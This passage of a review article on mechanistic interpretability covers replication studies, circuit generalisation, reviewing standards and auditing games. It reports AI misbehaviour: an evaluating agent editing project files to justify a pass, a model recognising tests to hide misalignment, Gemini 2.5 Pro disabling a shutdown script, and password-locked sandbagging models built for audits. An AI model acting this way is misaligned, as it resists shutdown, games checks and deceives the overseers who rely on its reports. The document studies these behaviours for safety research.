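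The human repositories passed 78.9% of items on average, compared with 75.0% for the AI replications and 75.7% for the open-ended AI projects. With ten projects in each group, these differences are too small to draw conclusions from. There is stronger evidence of a difference in statistical reporting, where six of the ten human repositories passed and none of the 20 AI projects did. However, all the generalisability failures were in human repositories, partly because their demonstration code was often written for one model architecture.

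Individual failures are more informative than the averages. One AI agent claimed strong support for its hypothesis about indirect object identification (IOI), although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference. Another reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples, and the rerun gave 0.72. Among the human repositories, one for erasing concepts from models lacked the code for its probes and for its tests against attacks, and one on how models track beliefs contained a notebook that wouldn't open.

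Three of the paper's authors judged the same projects with the same checklist and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported another 51 that they had missed. When Bai and colleagues stopped MechEvalAgent from running code, or showed it only the report, its agreement with the human judges fell from above 80% to about 45% on average. This is good evidence that reading a paper is a poor substitute for running its code.

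The 51 extra problems are less certain. Each project had only one human judge, so nobody measured how often two people would disagree. The judges rated the agent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they had helped build the system. Some disagreements were about interpretation. For instance, people and agents agreed only 30–40% of the time on whether code was redundant. In early runs, the evaluating agent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access to them.

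The generalisability test is the weakest part, because one success on a new model is enough to pass and the agent gets up to three attempts to find a suitable model. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan acknowledged that even human reviewers disagree about what it means for a study to generalise, and that the team did not know how to evaluate the evaluator.

### Rebuilding attribution graphs

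Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku because they don't have the model's weights or the cross-layer transcoder Anthropic trained for it. But they can rebuild the method and apply it to open models. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, describes several such efforts. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote a library called Circuit Tracer for small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and EleutherAI wrote another library. Goodfire built its own version and, in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, tried it on a mechanism researchers already understood.

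The new versions reproduced many of the original findings and gave generally sensible graphs, though nobody could interpret some parts. They also confirmed that cross-layer transcoders generally outperform single-layer ones on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, and on GPT-2 this was true even with the same number of parameters. The mechanisms in these small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku, and in many cases the error terms were too large for researchers to trace the important steps.

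When separate implementations agree, a coding error is unlikely, but they can still share a flaw in the method. Earlier work found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show features that work like entries in a lookup table, one for each combination of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this happens because training rewards transcoders for preserving information but not its geometric arrangement. If so, every correct implementation of the method would miss the helix.

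### Do other models plan their rhymes?

One of Anthropic's best-known findings is that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When researchers suppressed these features and injected one for another word, the ending changed only if they intervened at the line break. Across 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

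Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, split this finding into three claims and tested them on four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters:

| Claim | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Steering works at only one position | Yes | Yes, in all seven set-ups |
| That position is the line break | Yes | No, it is at or next to the end of the prompt |
| Features for the planned rhyme are active there | In about half of the poems | Not found |

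The first claim alone is weak evidence of planning. Jacopin's prompts ended just before the rhyming word, where steering can change the next word directly. Random features also had their largest effect at the end of the prompt, though it was much smaller. The effect was large enough to change what the model wrote in only two of the seven set-ups.

To address the objection that a model with one word left to write has nothing to plan, Jacopin ended the prompt at the line break, steered there, and had the models write the whole line. In one Gemma 2 2B set-up, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, compared with none without steering. The intervention was clearly strong, but it didn't change the rhyme at the end of the line.

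These tests all relied on transcoder features, which might have failed to capture a plan. Another experiment instead copied the whole residual stream at the line break, in every layer, from a poem that differed only in the last word before the break, which set a different rhyme. The new line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 when nothing was copied, a difference that could easily be chance. This is the strongest evidence that Gemma 2 2B does not plan at the line break, but the experiment covered only that model.

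Jacopin treats the result as a limit on Anthropic's finding rather than a refutation, and other work supports that reading. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and found that it was stronger in larger models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyming word and measured how much better they did at the line break than at the first word of the new line. In Gemma 3, this advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it was clearly above zero only in the largest model of each family.

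*What's the plan?* (2026) found that steering at the line break changes the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly as large, so size doesn't fully explain why results differ between models. Size may still matter within the Gemma family, since Jacopin found no such effect in Gemma 2 2B, though the two studies used different methods. We can't assume that every sufficiently large model plans rhymes at the line break, and a null result in a small model is weak evidence about Claude.

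### Does a circuit work on other prompts?

The names in the usual IOI prompt appear in the order John, Mary, John, Mary, which researchers call BABA. Swapping the first two names gives ABBA. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt that each model got right. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clearly separate groups, one for each name order. On a BABA prompt, four heads mark the right name as the second item in a pair, which causes name mover head 9.9 to attend to it. A single circuit for the whole task may therefore combine two somewhat different mechanisms.

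Since different edges can do the same job, a better test is to run the circuit from one kind of prompt on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) did this for several tasks and counted a failure only when faithfulness fell by more than resampling the data would explain. When the researchers replaced the names in IOI prompts with letters, each circuit failed on the other's prompts in all three models. Pairs that failed both ways still had an overlap of 0.30 to 0.48, so sharing many edges did not ensure that one circuit could replace the other. No pairs failed both ways in arithmetic or sequence completion.

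On a copying task, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits from different inputs differed in structure but still worked broadly on each other's inputs. This matters for Wu and colleagues' argument that a task may have no comprehensive circuit, because that argument rested mostly on differences between edges. They also have some evidence about function, including a circuit from one sentence that pushed the answer the wrong way on another.

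A newer result on subject-verb agreement, one of the tasks Wu and colleagues used, is more encouraging. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tested an agreement circuit on six changes to its original sentence template. The circuit scored 81–88% on most of them, compared with 83% on the original, and it also worked with new subjects and verbs. It failed when an adverb came just before the verb. The researchers suspect that its final components work only directly after a noun phrase. Reporting this specific exception is more useful than calling the circuit robust, because others can test it.

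Other circuits have done worse on new prompts. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) studied seven tasks involving cyclic sequences, such as months and weekdays, in a Qwen model. All seven circuits passed a sufficiency test on the prompts used to find them, but only three stayed above 0.80 on new prompts. The circular arrangement of the activations, however, passed its tests on new prompts for all seven tasks. So a claim about how the model represents months may hold more widely than a claim about which components use that representation.

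Roles assigned to single attention heads need the same check. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) found that heads can pass three common tests without performing a computation that transfers between prompts. Ablating the heads hurt task performance, the damage was reversible, and a probe could read the relevant information.

### Does it carry over to a larger model?

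A head's index in one model doesn't identify a corresponding head in another, so researchers first need a way to match components. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) learns a map from the components of a small model to those of a larger one and uses it to predict the larger model's circuit. From Llama 3 1B to 3B, the predicted circuits often matched or outperformed circuits found directly in the larger model, especially on arithmetic. On other tasks, the match was only partial.

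That comparison used CPR, which rewards overshooting, so a higher score doesn't show that the predicted circuit is more faithful or that the two models use the same algorithm. Induction heads remain the clearest case of a mechanism that recurs across models, partly because researchers identify them by what they do rather than where they are.

### A place to publish the checks

BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) described incremental work, such as repeating a known experiment, as "typically challenging to publish" and announced a new special track on reproducibility and reliability. The organisers were mainly concerned that popular methods can give plausible explanations of random networks and that some well-known findings may hold only for certain datasets or models.

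The track asks for papers of up to six pages that reproduce an established result and add something, such as a random baseline, an effect size, or a test on a new model or dataset. Review is double-blind. A related call, *The BlackboxNLP 2026 Reproducibility Challenge*, attributes the lack of venues for reproductions to their narrow scope. It invites people to strengthen a paper's baselines, remove parts of its method to see which ones matter, test it in new settings, or change how it measures success, and it welcomes negative results.

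Other projects make replications easier to run and find. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) is an open framework for building an experiment as a series of steps that others can rerun, and its developers used it to reproduce two established studies. Neuronpedia (2026), an interpretability platform, has a crowdsourced directory meant to help people find replications of a given paper. Lan and colleagues want review to continue after publication.

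Jacopin wrote the rhyme study for the BlackboxNLP track, although the paper doesn't state whether the workshop accepted it. The study limited Anthropic's claim and also corrected some of Jacopin's earlier work. An earlier study described its results as replicating Anthropic's steering experiment, but it confirmed only that steering works at a single position. It also reported rhyme features at the end of the prompt, but its code had read activations from the wrong point in the model, and at the correct point those activations were exactly zero.

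The study also shows why replications should report absolute effects. In one set-up, injecting a different feature raised the effect from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times, but the injected word's probability was still only 0.009.

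## What do reviewers ask of a paper?

A replication can correct a finding only after publication. Before then, the main check is usually a few reviewers, and the conferences' written rules leave most decisions about evidence to the reviewers' judgment.

### General rules for a specialised field

NeurIPS asks its 2026 reviewers to judge quality, clarity, significance and originality. Under quality, they decide whether theory or experiments support the claims, and whether the authors are honest about the work's weaknesses. Reproducibility comes under clarity, and a paper should ideally give an expert enough information to reproduce the results. New insights from evaluating existing methods count as much toward originality as a new method does.

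ICML uses similar criteria and has reviewers rate each one from 1 to 4. It tells them to check whether the experiments test the hypotheses, and to judge soundness separately from importance, so a modest result can get full marks for soundness. Evaluation and reproducibility also affect the overall recommendation, which runs from 1 to 6. An "accept" (5) requires both to be good or excellent, while a "weak accept" (4) allows for limited evaluation. Inadequate reproducibility is one of the listed grounds for a "reject" (2). Reviewers for the journal TMLR don't judge importance at all.

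Neither conference's reviewing criteria mention error bars, so a reviewer who wants them has to argue that the claims lack support without them. Authors can't easily blame the page limit for omitting them, because the NeurIPS template doesn't count appendices or the paper checklist toward its nine pages.

The criteria don't mention ablations, random networks or any other check specific to interpretability either. So a paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) has to include a random baseline only if one of its reviewers thinks to ask for it. The BlackboxNLP workshop's reproducibility track comes closer to setting a rule for this field, but it only lists a random baseline as one of several things a reproduction could add.

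NeurIPS has a category for negative results, which could suit many papers in this field, but its standards are high. A paper showing that a published circuit doesn't work in a larger model, for example, would need to analyse why, show that the failure matters, and contradict a widely held belief, although it wouldn't need to offer a solution. A plain failed replication would fit the BlackboxNLP track better. The same finding can also become harder to publish over time. In early 2025, it was surprising that SAE probes didn't consistently beat ordinary ones, but a similar result would probably surprise few reviewers now.

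Two other NeurIPS categories have different standards of evidence. A theory paper needs no experiments, so reviewers would judge a theorem about causal abstraction by its proof and assumptions. A "use-inspired" paper must address a real need outside the NeurIPS community and compare its method with what people already use, even if that isn't machine learning. A probe that detects harmful requests, for example, might need to be compared with a keyword filter.

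Reviewers also have limited time. ICLR (2026) reported that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference, or just over four each. With that workload, most probably don't rerun any code. This is a serious limitation, since MechEvalAgent agreed with human judges much less often when it couldn't run a project's code.

### How review changed the IOI paper

The best-documented case in this field is the IOI paper, which Wang and colleagues submitted to ICLR 2023. It originally defined the task as completing the prompt about John and Mary with "Mary". A critical reviewer pointed out that the experiments tested a weaker condition, whether the model scores "Mary" above "John". GPT-2 small does this much more reliably than it writes "Mary". Someone who helped reply to the reviewers recalls that the paper made the distinction clear only near the end of the process.

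The reviewer also objected to how the paper compared the circuit with the full model. The faithfulness gap compares their average logit differences. The alternative is to compare them on each prompt and average the absolute gaps:

average gap = average of |model − circuit|

Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 2, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Both average 3, so the faithfulness gap, which compares the two averages, is zero and the circuit looks perfect. But the circuit is off by 2 on each prompt, so the average per-prompt gap is 2.

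Comparing averages can be reasonable, because some variation between prompts is noise, and an explanation of why a model does well doesn't need to account for it. But understanding the model's failures requires knowing what happens on individual prompts.

The two main concerns the programme chairs identified in the reviews were that Wang and colleagues discussed limitations too thinly and that a few claims were overstated or poorly supported. The chairs asked them to discuss limitations more critically and to justify the claims or tone them down. An earlier abstract described a circuit of 28 heads for a task that "requires logical reasoning". The later one gives 26 heads and doesn't mention logical reasoning. It isn't clear whether the reviews prompted these changes, but the person who helped with the replies says the process substantially weakened several strong claims.

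After the reviewer's two objections, the task definition changed, but the published faithfulness score still compares averages. The reviewer also couldn't have found how badly the circuit does under causal scrubbing, because the IOI work inspired that test, which didn't exist at the time of the review.

### Which objections recur?

Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of how reviewers judge mechanistic interpretability papers. The evidence consists of individual cases, such as the IOI review, and researchers' lists of common problems in the field. These lists show what a well-informed reviewer could object to, but not how often reviewers raise these objections or which ones lead to rejection.

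Public reviews would be a biased sample for such a study. ICML publishes the reviews of all accepted papers, but publishes reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree. Authors with the harshest reviews may be the least likely to agree. At ICLR 2026, authors withdrew 5,042 of 19,525 valid submissions, about a quarter, so a study of only accepted and rejected papers would miss the withdrawn ones.

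Lan and colleagues and Barez and colleagues both list common weaknesses, along with ways to address them:

| Objection | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| The paper shows only favourable examples | Results on random or complete sets of inputs, including failures |
| It has no adequate baseline | The same analysis on a random network, and a comparison with single neurons or a method that looks only at behaviour |
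| It shows only a correlation | Ablation or activation patching |
| The explanation may not hold elsewhere | Tests on held-out data and on counterfactual inputs |

The two lists aren't independent, since the papers share three authors. Still, the earlier results on SAEs, probes and circuits include examples of each of these problems.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which ICLR accepted for 2026, recommends random baselines as routine, so reviewers who want one can now cite a paper from the conference itself. Lan and colleagues cite it under an earlier title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The new title makes a claim about the metrics rather than about SAEs, which fits the evidence better, though reviewers may not have prompted the change.

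Whether a paper should be faulted for its model size or number of tasks depends on earlier work. In 2022, finding a circuit in GPT-2 small was ambitious because most detailed work had used toy models. But the person who helped with the IOI replies later criticised the choice of an easy, algorithmic task. Such tasks may have drawn attention away from the memorised phrases and rough statistical rules that models also use. An author can answer these objections by adding a task and a larger model, or by limiting the claim to the task and model tested. Limiting the claim requires no new experiments, so a reviewer can reasonably insist on it even when adding a task and a larger model is impractical.

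Another kind of objection is that interpretability research isn't useful. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, wrote that people in the field are used to responses ranging "from skepticism to dismissal". Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to evaluate interpretability by whether it enables concrete decisions outside the field. Usefulness falls under significance in the conference criteria, so a paper could fail on usefulness and still be right about the mechanism.

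### Stating the assumptions

Because the conference rules are general, researchers have proposed more specific standards. Four proposals are easiest to compare by applying each to the same claim, that the 26-head circuit explains how GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John".

Lin and Liu want authors to disclose what has to be true for their evidence to support a causal claim. They propose five requirements:

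- The abstract states whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
- If it claims a cause, the abstract names the strategy for establishing it.
- A numbered section lists the assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each.
- Each core assumption comes with a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
- The authors discuss how their conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

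They list three assumptions behind the IOI claim: that the circuit includes every route by which the model does the task, that patching doesn't switch on parallel routes, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Once written down, these are fairly easy to challenge. The first is false, since Wang and colleagues found in their own search that the circuit was incomplete. The third depends on whether the behaviour is preferring "Mary" or writing it, which was the ICLR reviewer's objection. A disclosure section might have led the team to fix this before submission.

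The requirements for the abstract may matter more than they seem to. For its 2027 conference, ICLR had reviewers bid on papers using abstracts alone, before the full papers were due. An abstract that implies a causal claim without making one can therefore mislead reviewers when they bid.

Lin and Liu support their proposal with an audit of ten well-known papers:

| What the coder looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
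|---|---|---|---|
| A statement of the assumptions | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A test of the claim that could have failed | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A clear distinction between validation scores and assumptions | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A "yes" in the first row requires a dedicated section. One person did all the coding, and some of it seems too harsh. For example, the IOI paper is coded as one of the seven with no test that could have failed, but Wang and colleagues searched for gaps in the circuit, which tests the first assumption on Lin and Liu's list. Wang and colleagues also made a prediction about repeated names that could have failed.

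For the second audit, of 30 papers, two people coded each paper independently. They agreed on 57% of papers about how far the assumptions were disclosed. Given how often each coder used each answer, they would have agreed on about 42% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

κ = (0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.26

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was higher for the other three questions, between 0.43 and 0.56. Lin and Liu counted 19 of 30 papers as using a validation score in place of stated assumptions when they resolved coders' disagreements by a strict rule, and 26 by a permissive one. A further coder's answers on disclosure agreed with the strict version barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.08).

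Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement supports their case, because papers that stated their assumptions clearly would be easier to code. That may be part of the explanation, but the coders may also have disagreed because they had only abstracts to go on and had to guess. The proposal doesn't really depend on these numbers, because the IOI example alone shows that writing down assumptions can expose a weak one.

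### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

Lee and colleagues want to use interpretability to evaluate models, but argue that its claims must first be falsifiable, predictive and reproducible. A falsifiable claim is one that a targeted test could prove wrong. A predictive claim helps anticipate which inputs will cause problems. A reproducible claim must hold on inputs unlike the ones that suggested it, in addition to producing the same numbers from the same code.

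They illustrate this with a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that in the training data every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el" could then represent either "doctor" or "male", and no example from that data can distinguish the two. If it represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias. If it represents "male", the neuron isn't evidence of bias. A researcher could tell which it represents by testing the model on sentences about female doctors and male teachers.

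The IOI claim does well on two of these standards, since it is falsifiable and correctly predicted the errors from repeated names. It does less well on reproducibility, because circuits traced on individual prompts differ with the order of the two names. A claim limited to one name order would be easier to reproduce but would cover fewer prompts.

Lee and colleagues don't specify how many new inputs are enough, or how different they must be. Two reviewers could therefore apply the standard to the same circuit and reach opposite verdicts.

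### Five dimensions

Barez and colleagues are more specific. They propose evaluating methods and findings on five dimensions, each with its own metrics. For the IOI claim, the dimensions would lead to questions like these:

| Dimension | Question about the IOI circuit |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the heads' importance scores match what happens when researchers intervene on them? |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the 26 heads account for, and on how many prompts? |
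| Stability | Does the same circuit appear with other settings, random seeds and wordings? |
| Causal validity | Are the heads necessary, sufficient and specific to this task? |
| Human interpretability | Can people predict GPT-2 small's answers better once they know about the circuit? |

They also recommend that researchers first define the behaviour and what would count as success, then choose baselines, and only then apply the method under varied settings. The last step is to report results on all five dimensions, including the unfavourable results.

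One measure of completeness is coverage, the share of prompts on which intervening on the components changes the result by at least a threshold τ. Suppose the effects on five prompts are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.0. Coverage is 80% if τ is 0.3, 60% if it is 0.5 and 40% if it is 1.0. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds may have little theoretical basis. Reporting coverage at several thresholds would show readers how much it depends on the threshold chosen.

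For stability, they propose testing whether an effect survives rewording:

consistency = 1 − (variance of the effect across paraphrases) / (average squared effect)

If the effect is 1 on one paraphrase and 3 on another, the variance is 1, the average squared effect is 5 and the consistency is 0.8. A component with an effect of 0.01 on both would score 1, so this measure is useful only alongside the size of the effect.

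One measure of sensitivity to a method's settings is the gap between the best and worst results, divided by the average. If three settings give 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the sensitivity is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Trying more settings can widen the gap but never narrow it, so a researcher who tries very few will often look more robust than one who checks carefully. Reviewers should compare these scores only between papers that varied the same settings over similar ranges.

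The framework would give the IOI claim a mixed profile, with strong results on some measures of causal validity and weaker ones on completeness and stability. It wouldn't produce a decision on whether to accept the paper, because it has no rule for combining the dimensions. That is probably sensible, since a single total would allow a high score for readability to offset evidence that the circuit doesn't exist.

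### Reviewing after publication

Lan and colleagues propose continuing review after publication on a shared platform, where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and small corrections that don't justify a paper of their own. Researchers would also debate guidelines there and revise them as evidence came in. Software would track which claims depend on which assumptions.

Suppose a paper's claim about the IOI circuit depends on one circuit handling both name orders. If someone later found separate circuits for the two orders, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it. It could do the same when a new test, such as causal scrubbing, appears. Stricter rules at submission can't solve the problem of claims that later work puts in doubt.

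The main difficulty is getting people to take part, because checking a small part of someone else's paper takes time and does little for a career. Lan and colleagues suggest public profiles that credit people for reviews, replications and partial results, much as GitHub records contributions to software. They haven't yet recruited users, so it isn't known whether this would be enough. They published the proposal at ACL, a major language-processing conference, in July 2026, but publication there doesn't mean the conference adopted it.

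These proposals agree on a lot, but Fazl Barez co-wrote all of them except Lin and Liu's, so the agreement partly reflects one researcher's views.

### Cost, thresholds and box-ticking

The most obvious objection is cost. Testing a method on three models with five seeds, four settings and three sets of paraphrases takes 180 runs, not counting any study with human participants. Barez and colleagues accept that evaluating all five dimensions could be too expensive for large studies. If reviewers always demanded it, they would favour well-funded laboratories and discourage work on large models, where each run costs most.

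A fairer rule would tie the required evidence to the claim. If a paper claims only that one head affects the logit difference on one template, it needs an ablation and matched random controls, but not a user study. If it claims to have found how language models in general identify indirect objects, it needs several models and many kinds of prompt. Barez and colleagues already suggest different priorities for different methods, such as agreement across seeds for SAEs and side effects for steering vectors.

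Another worry is that formal standards would stifle new ideas. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should set only minimal requirements, justify each one, and let people remove any that prove arbitrary. They cite a precedent from biology, the MIAME standard, which specifies the minimum information researchers must report about a microarray experiment. A reporting rule is less restrictive than a required score, because an unusual method can satisfy the rule without doing well on a metric designed for something else.

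Authors can also comply with a checklist without informing reviewers. ACL requires authors to state whether they described the limitations of their work. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ticked "yes" for *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* and added "This paper has a Limitations section." A reviewer still has to read that section to learn what the limitations are. Similarly, an author could satisfy a careless reviewer by writing "we assume that the circuit is complete".

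Lin and Liu anticipate this and want reviewers to distinguish real tests from boilerplate. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and want guidelines to be only one part of an evaluation. Reviewers can guard against this by asking authors which result would have changed their conclusion. That question is hard to answer with a stock phrase, and a reviewer can check whether the experiments could have produced that result.

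ICML tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations. If reviewers instead treat each disclosed assumption as a reason to reject the paper, authors will learn to list only harmless ones. Authors could also avoid Lin and Liu's rule, because it applies only to papers that use causal language. An author could replace "these heads cause the preference" with "these heads are associated with the preference", run no further experiments, and leave many readers with the same impression.

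## Must an explanation be useful to count?

Reviewers who call interpretability research useless are not disputing its accuracy. A correct explanation may have no use yet, and a tool may work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Researchers disagree about how much present usefulness should guide their choice of what to work on.

### The pragmatic case

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team reported that it had moved away from this goal over the previous year, partly because AI was progressing rapidly and partly because the field's useful results had come from very incomplete understanding, while complete understanding still looked far off. The team considers its strongest argument to be that the new approach seems to be having an impact. In the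 team's view, networks have some legible structure that drives most of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. Researchers have made little progress on the tail.

The post's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's usual alignment tests, but only because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) worked no better than this simple vector. The DeepMind team notes that the vector may also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would create the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but the team considers this unlikely.

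The team wants every project to have a "North Star", which is its real goal, and a proxy task that researchers can score today to track progress towards that goal. If the goal is to catch a future model that hides its intentions, the proxy task might be to find a secret objective planted in a current model. Success on a good proxy task would convince you that you had made progress on the real goal. By this standard, the team thinks it wasted much of 2024 on improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, because nobody knew what a somewhat lower error would make possible. It learned more from testing SAEs as probes, where they did poorly.

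A prediction that could turn out wrong can serve as a proxy task, even without an application, provided that the phenomenon matters for the real goal. Much of the work on GPT-2 small would probably not meet that condition, since the team worries that findings about such small models are quirks that won't carry over to larger ones.

The DeepMind team also recommends "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning before anything more complicated. It used this approach to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. The written reasoning suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they never needed to look at its activations.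 In a later test by another group, the same fix did not always work on some of OpenAI's Codex models. The approach also depends on the written reasoning reflecting what the model is doing, and developers can rely on this less as models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

### The ambitious case

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, gave a personal defence of the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading, whereas a proper debugger shows at once which assumptions were wrong. The difference matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is honest and that it is pretending to be.

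Gao also argues that understanding why a safety method works gives people a better chance of predicting when it will fail on future models. Scores on current models can't settle this claim, because it is about models that don't exist yet.

As evidence of progress, Gao points to models that OpenAI trained to have few connections. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The faithfulness test for the sparse models was also slightly stricter, since it replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training data instead of just the task. But the comparison is less direct because these are new models, and neurons picked at random from them are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Gao also concedes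 that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest metrics researchers can think of.

One reply to Gao questions whether full understanding is a coherent goal, since no person can hold all of a large model's details in mind. A person might instead answer one question at a time, but to be certain of an answer, they would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that could overturn it. The reply also questions how aiming only for more certainty than today's methods allow would differ from the pragmatic approach. The difference may be mostly patience. Another reply suggests calling a line of research promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, whereas the DeepMind team checks for results after about two weeks.

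Commenters replying to the DeepMind post object more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their work would be good for. That is true, but these examples include only successes, so they don't show how many equally curious researchers found nothing. The DeepMind team agrees that some of the field should follow its curiosity, and argues only that too many researchers already do. It has little evidence for this, and admits that it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. By 2026 the disagreement was prominent enough that Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed a proposed ICML workshop programme around it.

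### Judging research by the decisions it changes

A middle position came out of the Actionable Interpretability Workshop (2025) at ICML, which asked for comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning and also invited papers arguing that usefulness is the wrong goal. Orgad and colleagues call a piece of work actionable if it leads someone to make a decision, outside interpretability itself, that they would not otherwise have made. They rate work on two scales:

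- *Concreteness* is how precisely the work specifies an action. "Could inform safety research" is near the bottom, and exact instructions are at the top.
- *Validation* is how well someone has tested that the action helps.

The IOI circuit is low on both scales. Orgad and colleagues still consider such exploratory work essential, so their standard is a way to track progress, not a test every paper must pass. They are stricter about comparisons. If researchers use SAEs to make a model refuse harmful requests, for example, the results should beat a well-written prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning, not just another interpretability method. Of the papers submitted to the workshop, 21.8% were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

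Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues agree that explanations rarely influence real work, but they blame missing foundations (*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, 2026). Hullman thinks no new framework is needed (*Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*).

In decision theory, the value of information is how much it improves the expected result of a decision, so even an entirely correct explanation is worth nothing if it leaves the decision unchanged. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw. Releasing a flawed model causes a loss of 100, and delaying any release causes a loss of 5. Without more information, releasing has an expected loss of 10, so the developer should delay and accept the loss of 5. With a perfect audit, the developer would delay only if the model was flawed, which reduces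 the expected loss to 0.5, so the audit is worth 4.5. If ordinary testing had already reduced the expected loss to 1, the same audit would be worth only 0.5.

This is a good way to value an audit, where the decision is known, but it is much less helpful for basic research, where nobody can list the decisions a finding might affect in ten years.

### Can auditors find a planted flaw?

Auditing games test usefulness directly, because the organisers know the right answer. In the game that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025, only the team without access to the model's internals and training data failed to find the hidden objective. The DeepMind team admires the experiment but points out that a small part of the training data was obviously suspicious, so some solutions were essentially clever text searches.

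*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the game harder by including models that did not sandbag. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged by imitating a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Some of the models also had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

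The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, while coin flips would have averaged 2.5. They suspected all three innocent models and were confident that one of the sandbaggers was safe to deploy. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer from a test restored the sandbaggers' full performance on that test, but sometimes also improved innocent models.

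The probes had pointed to the sandbagger that the auditors cleared, and relying on them would have given somewhat better predictions. The auditors understandably didn't trust the probes enough, because the probes also reacted to the double negatives and the auditors had no good way to tell which detections were correct. One team and five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the game does show that auditors can have an informative signal and not act on it.

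In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, so that they could repeat the game many times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent could always chat with the model and had one extra tool at a time, with 16 runs per model. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

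| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
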